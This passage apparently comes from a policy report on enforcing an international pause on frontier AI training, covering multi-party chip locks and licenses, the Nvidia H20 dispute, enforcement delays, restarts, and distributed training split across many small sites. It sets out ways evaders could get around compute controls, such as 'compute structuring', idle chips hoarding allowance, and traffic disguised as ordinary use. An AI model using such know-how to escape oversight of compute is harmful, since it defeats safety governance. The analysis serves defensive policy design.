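Finke cites Aarne and Petrie's mutual keys as a favorable scenario but assumes that states won't have them. Compliance would then depend mainly on reputation. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that states could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so a member could leave and resume training before an outsider finished building a rival site.

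If restarting licensed chips required mutual keys under a 2-of-2 rule, the United States could give notice, wait four months and still be unable to restart its chips unless China signed, so it would have no quick way to use its legal right to leave. Finke ranks sovereignty second among four criteria for ending an agreement, and warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Mutual keys would make such a violation harder, but they could also discourage states from joining. A neutral custodian could hold release licenses and hand them over when the notice period ended, but both sides would have to trust the custodian.

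Under 5-of-5, all the chips would stop if the departing state no longer signed, including those in the states that stay. Under 3-of-5, the other four states could keep signing and divide the key again among themselves without changing the public key in the chips. They would have to delete their old shares, because otherwise the departing state could combine its share with two of the old ones and sign.

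Aarne and Petrie expect a state with its own chip industry to leave gradually, by producing chips without the restrictions. Other states would have time to notice and respond, partly because no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

They also model when breaking an agreement would pay. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe 0. If the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and *P* is the first defector's chance of winning, defection pays when

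1.5 × 0.9 × *P* > 1,

or when *P* is above about 74 percent. These values are illustrative, and the result changes a lot with the value of winning. But a state that could unlock its own chips and freeze everyone else's might well expect a chance above 74 percent. A mutual veto could therefore make an agreement less stable if one side's locks failed.

### Nvidia, China and the H20

China has already objected to a suspected remote switch. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking.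 The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents. The quoted statement names no expert and contains no technical evidence.

Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors for remote access or control, Qian (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Nvidia published a longer statement in English and Chinese the following week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

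That statement, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, includes David Reber's warning about hackers and calls built-in switches single points of failure. It notes that MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems use Nvidia's processors, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts software that lets owners disable their own devices but rejects hardware controls that owners can't remove.

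Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving its own access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. The government split each chip's key between two agencies, but both were its own, so the split did little to reassure foreigners. Joint licensing by rival states would address that concern better, but it wouldn't satisfy Nvidia's demand for user control, because a halt needs a lock that the owner can't remove.

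Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Beijing urged Chinese companies in August 2025 to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work. President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, but China soon restricted imports to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether China wanted to protect its own chip industry, improve its security or gain bargaining power. In May 2026, Trump said China had declined the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, which relays the Financial Times. The New York Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) found that by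 November Nvidia was selling only small amounts of the H200 in China.

These events suggest that a government may treat even a suspected foreign-controlled switch as a security problem. They are only weak evidence that locks would drive buyers away, since China had other reasons to prefer domestic chips and Nvidia denied that the H20 had a lock.

NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government also announced a rule against remote access to advanced American chips through overseas data centers. The rule restricts who may use the chips and doesn't require a shutdown mechanism, but it gives foreign buyers another reason to worry about American control.

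### What the safeguards leave exposed

There are replies to most of the objections, though each leaves some risk.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A government refuses licenses to harm a rival | Require several parties to refuse | Allies may refuse together, or keep signing for a violator |
| A thief copies the signing keys | Split each key and use different keys for different batches of chips | A successful thief can still unlock a whole batch |
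| A saboteur destroys the keys | Keep encrypted backups in several countries | Thieves have more copies to steal |
| The signing office or its network fails | Issue licenses that last for days, and deliver them by satellite or by hand | Chips run for days after a justified refusal |
| The lock contains a hidden weakness | Publish and audit the design | Auditors may miss something |
| Hospitals or military systems lose their computers | Exempt small clusters and approved programs | Owners may use exempt chips for forbidden work |
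| Buyers choose chips without locks | Require locks from every manufacturer | Countries outside the agreement can still make unlocked chips |

In Petrie's main design, the factory builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody could cancel a stolen key or replace a destroyed one on chips already sold. Even if a million chips were split evenly among 20 keys, one theft would unlock 50,000 of them, far more than a forbidden training run requires. If someone destroyed a key and all its backups, those 50,000 chips, worth about $1.6 billion at the MIRI draft's price, would stop for good once their licenses ran out.

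Open designs would make it easier to find deliberate weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened an encryption standard, and warn that such flaws could be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure. Instead of trusting one design, two rival blocs could each build a security processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. The extra hardware might double the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, or about $31 million for Hall 4. Using two processors would protect both blocs from a secret bypass, but a fault in either one could stop the chip.

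Nvidia's medical examples matter less if the locks go only on specialized AI chips, as Aarne and Petrie recommend, because an MRI machine could keep its ordinary processor. A hospital might still depend on AI chips in a data center, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes permanent permissions that would protect the hospital's work. Chips could always run in small, isolated clusters, or run programs that authorities had approved, such as a model that reads medical scans. If the limit were 16 H100s, as in the MIRI draft, the small clusters would be too slow to make a forbidden run practical. But authorities might discover only later that an approved model was dangerous, and they would have no reliable way to withdraw the permission.

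Military exemptions are harder to contain. A state is unlikely to let a rival switch off the computers that run its air defenses, but it could hide a forbidden training run on them. Inspectors would have to check the exempt clusters in person, and militaries usually refuse that kind of access.

### Compared with the operator's own switch

When only the operator can stop a cluster, a foreign government can't shut it down by withholding a license, and no lost signing key can disable a million chips. Mistakes also cost less. At the hardware cost used earlier, a needless one-day stop wastes about $216,000 of machine time at Hall 4, but about $22 million across a million chips, not counting the services customers lose.

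But the operator may want the forbidden run to finish, and its government may protect it. Local control can also be stolen. An attacker with forged administrator credentials could keep Hall 4's jobs running, while a license would eventually expire regardless of any command from the local administrator's account.

For accidents at a cooperative company, the operator's switch is usually better because it is faster and affects fewer people. A remote key is worth its risks mainly for large clusters in states that don't trust each other to enforce the halt. Even there, a 3-of-5 rule would protect owners from one hostile government only if no three of the five parties routinely voted together.

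## How delay and unauthorized startup interact

No matter who controls the shutdown, a stop order achieves little if the cluster finishes its forbidden training run before the chips are turned off. A stopped cluster may also start again, and its computing adds up across restarts because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint. A simple model can estimate how fast enforcers have to act and how much computing restarts add. Unless a source is named, the results are this report's own calculations from assumed inputs.

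### Computing during the delay

The response delay is the sum of five steps:

delay = noticing + authenticating + deciding + delivering the order + executing it.

The cluster keeps working throughout, so

computing done = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × delay.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training job uses. The newsletter Import AI (2024) reported 43 percent for a run by the company Prime Intellect before counting communication, and 41.4 percent with the work spread across the United States, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 10,000 H100s with a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP a second each do about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP an hour, or 3.4 × 10^23 a day. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which makes each chip 2.5 times faster than assumed here. A cautious enforcer would divide the time limits below by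 2.5.

In the invented Norwegian case, the Canadian officer needed 20 minutes to authenticate the report and another 55 to get a decision. If delivering the order took 5 minutes and canceling the jobs took 10, these last four steps would take 90 minutes. The US government also reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June. Longer delays are realistic too. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems four days before the source was discovered, and California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. The table compares the computing done in each period with the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP.

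| Delay | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 0.003% of the limit | 2% | 21% |
| 4 days | 0.2% | 1.4 times the limit | 14 times |
| 15 days | 0.8% | 5 times | 51 times |
| Time to reach the limit | 5 years | 70 hours | 7 hours |

A 90-minute response would be fast enough to stop a new training run at any of these sites before it reached the draft's limit. At the largest site, it would be too slow to stop further training of an older model, because the limit for such training is only 10^23 FLOP, which 100,000 chips reach in 42 minutes.

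If a run is secret, noticing it is probably the longest part of the delay. Suppose inspectors need 20 days to notice a run and 90 minutes for everything else. Halving the 90 minutes would shorten the total delay by less than 0.2 percent. At a monitored site, where inspectors might notice a run within minutes, the same improvement would nearly halve the total delay.

Other proposals would allow more time. Koopmanschap and Barten list strict training limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach the highest. The two proposals with that limit also cap a cluster's speed, at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP a second. The lower cap corresponds to about 10,000 H100s at peak speed. A speed cap is useful because it limits how much computing a cluster can do before officials respond. But a limit of 10^27 FLOP also permits a thousand times as much training as a limit of 10^24.

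Better algorithms shorten the time available. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the 70 hours for 10,000 chips would shrink to 23 hours after one year. If it fell by a factor of 60, the top of the range Barnett cites, the time would shrink to 70 minutes.

### The right length for a license

Suppose the chips run constantly under an operating license of length *L*. If a decision to refuse renewal is equally likely to come at any point in the license period, the chips stop after *L*/2 on average and *L* at worst. The worst case deserves more weight because an owner who expects to be caught quickly can start a forbidden run just after a renewal.

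A license can last no longer than the time left after the earlier steps. With 10,000 chips, noticing and deciding might take 24 of the 70 hours allowed, so a license could last at most 46 hours. With 100,000 chips, the whole allowance is 7 hours, so the same 24-hour delay would exceed it before any license expired.

Petrie's security blocks count operations instead of hours, which suits a FLOP limit better. If none of the 10,000 chips ever held an allowance for more than 10^20 FLOP, the cluster could do at most 10^24 FLOP after a refusal, no matter how quickly the owner used the allowances. An engineer would first have to work out how many operations in a block correspond to one FLOP of training.

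Short licenses make lawful chips more vulnerable to network failures. A chip that renews only when its license runs out will stop if that happens during an outage. The next table uses an invented rate of four 12-hour outages a year and a value of $9,000 an hour for Hall 4's machine time.

| License length | Computing by 10,000 chips after a refusal, at worst | False stops at Hall 4 | Machine time lost per year |
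|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9% of the limit | 4 a year | $324,000 |
| 1 day | 34% | 2 a year | $108,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4 times the limit | 1 in 3.5 years | $15,000 |
| 30 days | 10 times | 1 in 15 years | $3,600 |

For a site this size, a one-day license seems better value than a weekly one. It costs about $93,000 more a year in machine time, on hardware worth $310 million, and keeps the worst case well below the limit. Customers' losses could change that judgment.

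Earlier renewal would prevent many false stops. If a chip with a one-day license replaced it every 12 hours, it would always have at least 12 hours left when an outage began, so none of the outages in the example would stop it. A refused chip would run for 18 hours on average instead of 12, but the worst case would still be one day.

Some locks can't support short licenses. Petrie describes a backup block that uses no cryptography and instead stores 10,000 secret bits, which the license issuer also knows. Each license reveals 50 of them. About 100 licenses over five years would expose at most half the secret, and an attacker would then need about a year of guessing to forge one. Daily licenses would reveal more than 90,000 bits over the same period, which is more than the block contains, so Petrie proposes monthly licenses for these blocks. If an owner defeated every other kind of block on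 the chip, the backup might take a month to stop the chip, and 10,000 chips could do ten times the permitted training in that time.

### A command backed by a license

Suppose an authority sends a stop command and refuses the next weekly license at the same time. Operators obey the command 90 percent of the time, and their chips stop within 1.5 hours. The other chips run until their licenses expire, after 84 hours on average. The average delay is

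0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 84 = 9.75 hours,

or about 9.8 hours, but a stop can take the full seven days.

The average delay of 9.8 hours makes the arrangement look safer than it is, because 10,000 chips do only about 14 percent of the forbidden amount in that time. When the command fails, the chips have a 58 percent chance of running past 70 hours, when they reach the full amount. About one order in 17 would therefore fail to prevent a full forbidden run. A one-day license would cut the average delay to about 2.6 hours and stop the chips before the limit in every case.

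Disobedience also isn't random, because an owner who wants to finish a run will ignore every command. The relevant average for that owner is 84 hours. The 90 percent figure is useful mainly in planning for accidents at cooperative companies.

### Clusters that start again

Suppose that *s* clusters start illicitly each year and that each runs for *D* years before somebody stops it. On average, about *s* × *D* of them are running at any time. With four starts a year and 30 days for each, the average is

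4 × 30 ÷ 365 = 0.33 clusters.

If the starts are random and independent, at least one illicit cluster is running 28 percent of the time. Even an average of a third of a cluster running at any given time is significant, because a cluster with 10,000 chips does ten times the permitted training in its 30 days.

Fewer starts and faster stops reduce the average equally, but only faster stops can keep a cluster that does start below the limit. If enforcers prevented three of the four starts, the remaining cluster would still exceed the limit tenfold. If they instead stopped all four clusters within 2.5 days, none would reach it.

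Smaller clusters are the hardest to stop quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. Enforcers would have about a month to find a thousand-chip cluster before it passed the limit.

Restarts increase *s*. If half of all stopped clusters start again, four original starts lead to eight in total, and the average number running doubles to 0.66. A cluster could also run five times for 15 hours each. No single run would come near the limit, but the five together would pass it if the owner kept the checkpoints. Enforcers therefore have to add up a cluster's computing across restarts.

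The next table compares three ways to keep a cluster stopped, assuming four attempts a year to restart 10,000 chips. The success rates and running times are illustrative.

| Arrangement | What the owner needs to restart | Assumed result | Clusters running on average | Computing per successful restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command only | A command or a power button | Every attempt succeeds and lasts 30 days | 0.33 | 10 times the limit |
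| Sealed power cut | A broken seal or another power supply | Every attempt succeeds, but an alarm leads to a stop in 2 days | 0.02 | 70% of the limit |
| Chips that start with no allowance | A new license or a way around the locks | One attempt in 20 obtains a 7-day license by fraud | 0.004 | 2.4 times the limit |

The sealed power cut performs well only because somebody responds to the alarm within two days. If a state expelled the inspectors, as North Korea did, the restarted chips might run for months. Chips with no starting allowance would prevent most restarts without anyone responding. In this example, however, the rare restart that succeeded would be more serious, because a fraudulent license lasts longer than the two-day response to an alarm. These chips would lose their advantage if the owner had learned to defeat the locks.

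### A short power cut with a long effect

Suppose Hall 4's chips had Petrie's locks and enough allowance left to run for six more days when Canada decided to stop them. If Canada only had the issuer refuse new licenses, the chips could do twice the forbidden amount of computation before they stopped. If it only cut the power, the owner could restore it after the police left and continue the run.

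Together, the two measures would stop the chips at once and keep them stopped. Because the allowance resets at power-up, cutting the power for a few minutes would erase the remaining six days. The owner could turn the electricity back on, but the chips wouldn't work without a new license. Canada would need access to the breakers only once and wouldn't have to guard them afterward.

Cutting the power erases the allowance only if the chips themselves lose electricity. If a grid operator disconnected the building and its batteries took over, the blocks would keep their allowance. An owner might also try to keep the blocks powered with a small hidden battery, so designers would have to test how quickly the allowance disappears.

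Canceling the jobs wouldn't erase the allowance either, because it falls only when the chip computes. An idle chip with its power on could keep six days of computing for a month and then use it. Each new license also adds to the allowance, so a chip that idled through four weekly renewals could accumulate four weeks of computing unless the issuer or the block capped the total. An order to pause a licensed cluster should therefore require staff to switch the chips off briefly, even if they leave the rest of the hall running.

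The combination would work less well with Petrie's earlier firmware licenses, because an owner could have saved some to use after the cut. It would also make lawful clusters more fragile. If a storm knocked out both the power and the internet, chips would lose their allowance and be unable to request a new one, and a longer license wouldn't help. Data centers would need a backup channel for license requests as well as backup power.

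### Training below the cluster threshold

An evader could avoid running a large cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns of "compute structuring", dividing hardware or training to stay below a regulatory threshold, much as a money launderer divides bank deposits. To stay below the MIRI draft's threshold, an evader could put up to 16 H100s in each of many buildings and connect them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

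A method called DiLoCo makes training across separate sites practical by reducing how often the chips exchange updates. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites average their changes, and compression makes the messages smaller. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, simulated such runs with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, and gave the evader up to 740 days.

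| Training computing | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The 740 days come from a formula for the longest run worth attempting. When chips and algorithms improve quickly and budgets grow quickly, a slow run is overtaken by one that starts later with better resources. At recent rates, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a halt would slow all three, which raises that limit to about two years. A successful halt would therefore make it more attractive to evade the halt with a slow run.

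The result for 10^24 FLOP is less alarming than its low price suggests, because Scher and colleagues had already calculated that a single permitted set of 16 H100s could reach that limit in two years. A second site adds little. The two-site network takes 740 days to reach 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so in six months it would do only about a third of the limit, contrary to Rahman's claim that the simulated evaders would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins in that time. The run of 10^25 FLOP for about $31 million is a more serious problem, because many companies could afford it and it would exceed the limit tenfold.

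The models would be worse than ones trained centrally with the same amount of compute, because averaging many separately trained copies wastes work and each site has too little memory for a very large model. Rahman estimates that the run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient central run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Its main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's limit. It performed better than the simulator assumes in several respects, which supports the claim that such training works. The precise site counts above 10^25 FLOP are much less certain.

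### Finding and stopping the sites

Response time matters little against such a network compared with finding the sites. A 15-day reporting delay is only 2 percent of a 740-day run, whereas the same delay lets 100,000 chips in one place exceed the limit 51 times over.

They also have to stop all the sites at the same time. Newer versions of DiLoCo can continue after losing some of their sites, so seizing 5 of 34 would slow the run by only about 15 percent. The seizure would also alert the evader, who could then move the rest. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections across the suspected network.

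The startup formula also applies to replacement sites. An evader who opened 24 sites a year and kept each running for 17 months would have 34 in operation on average. To halve that number, enforcers would have to find each site in eight and a half months or prevent half of the openings.

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends the first four in the table.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
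|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB per unregistered cluster | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

MIRI has already added the memory limit to its draft. Before that, an evader could equip each site with 50 older A100 chips, which together compute slightly less than 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so each site could hold a larger model. Rahman estimates that the memory limit forces an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and raises the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50 percent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*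 (2026), a summary published a month earlier, reported that the cost nearly doubles. The limit does not affect the cheapest evasion in the simulation, which uses two sites with 16 H100s each, because each site has exactly the permitted amount of memory.

Capping internet connections at 10 megabits a second would raise the hardware cost of an evader's 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the run needs less than 40 megabits a second at each site, which is slower than an average American home connection, so an effective cap would slow everyone's internet. Traffic monitoring also fails, because an evader can encrypt the data and vary its timing to resemble ordinary use.

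Whistleblowers look more promising, particularly against large networks. MIRI's summary argues that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and that one of the technicians would surely report the operation. Rahman's later figures weaken that argument for smaller runs. A few trusted people could maintain 34 sites, and a state could keep them quiet by threatening them or their families. Purchase records may be a better way to detect a network of that size, because the evader still has to obtain more than 500 AI chips.

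### When FLOP is the wrong measure

The model measures harm by the amount of computing done. That is reasonable for a treaty limit, but the limit only roughly tracks danger. If officials stop a run at 99 percent of 10^24 FLOP, the remaining checkpoint is almost as capable as the finished AI model. Improving an existing AI model may also take far less computing than training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that substantial danger will come from further training or use of existing models.

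In 90 minutes, sixteen H100s can do only 0.003 percent of the forbidden amount of training, as the first table shows, but they could also use a finished model to run agents that break into a power company. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can automate AI research, because they could find more efficient training methods through inference alone. Those methods would reduce the computing that everyone else needs.

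Some harmful acts also finish before any of these procedures can begin. Copying one terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. The Canadian officer in the Norwegian case would still be authenticating the report, and stopping the cluster afterward wouldn't recover the copy. A data center could prevent this only with controls already in place, such as a limit on outgoing traffic. Under a limit of 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days, although an attacker could shorten that by compressing the weights.
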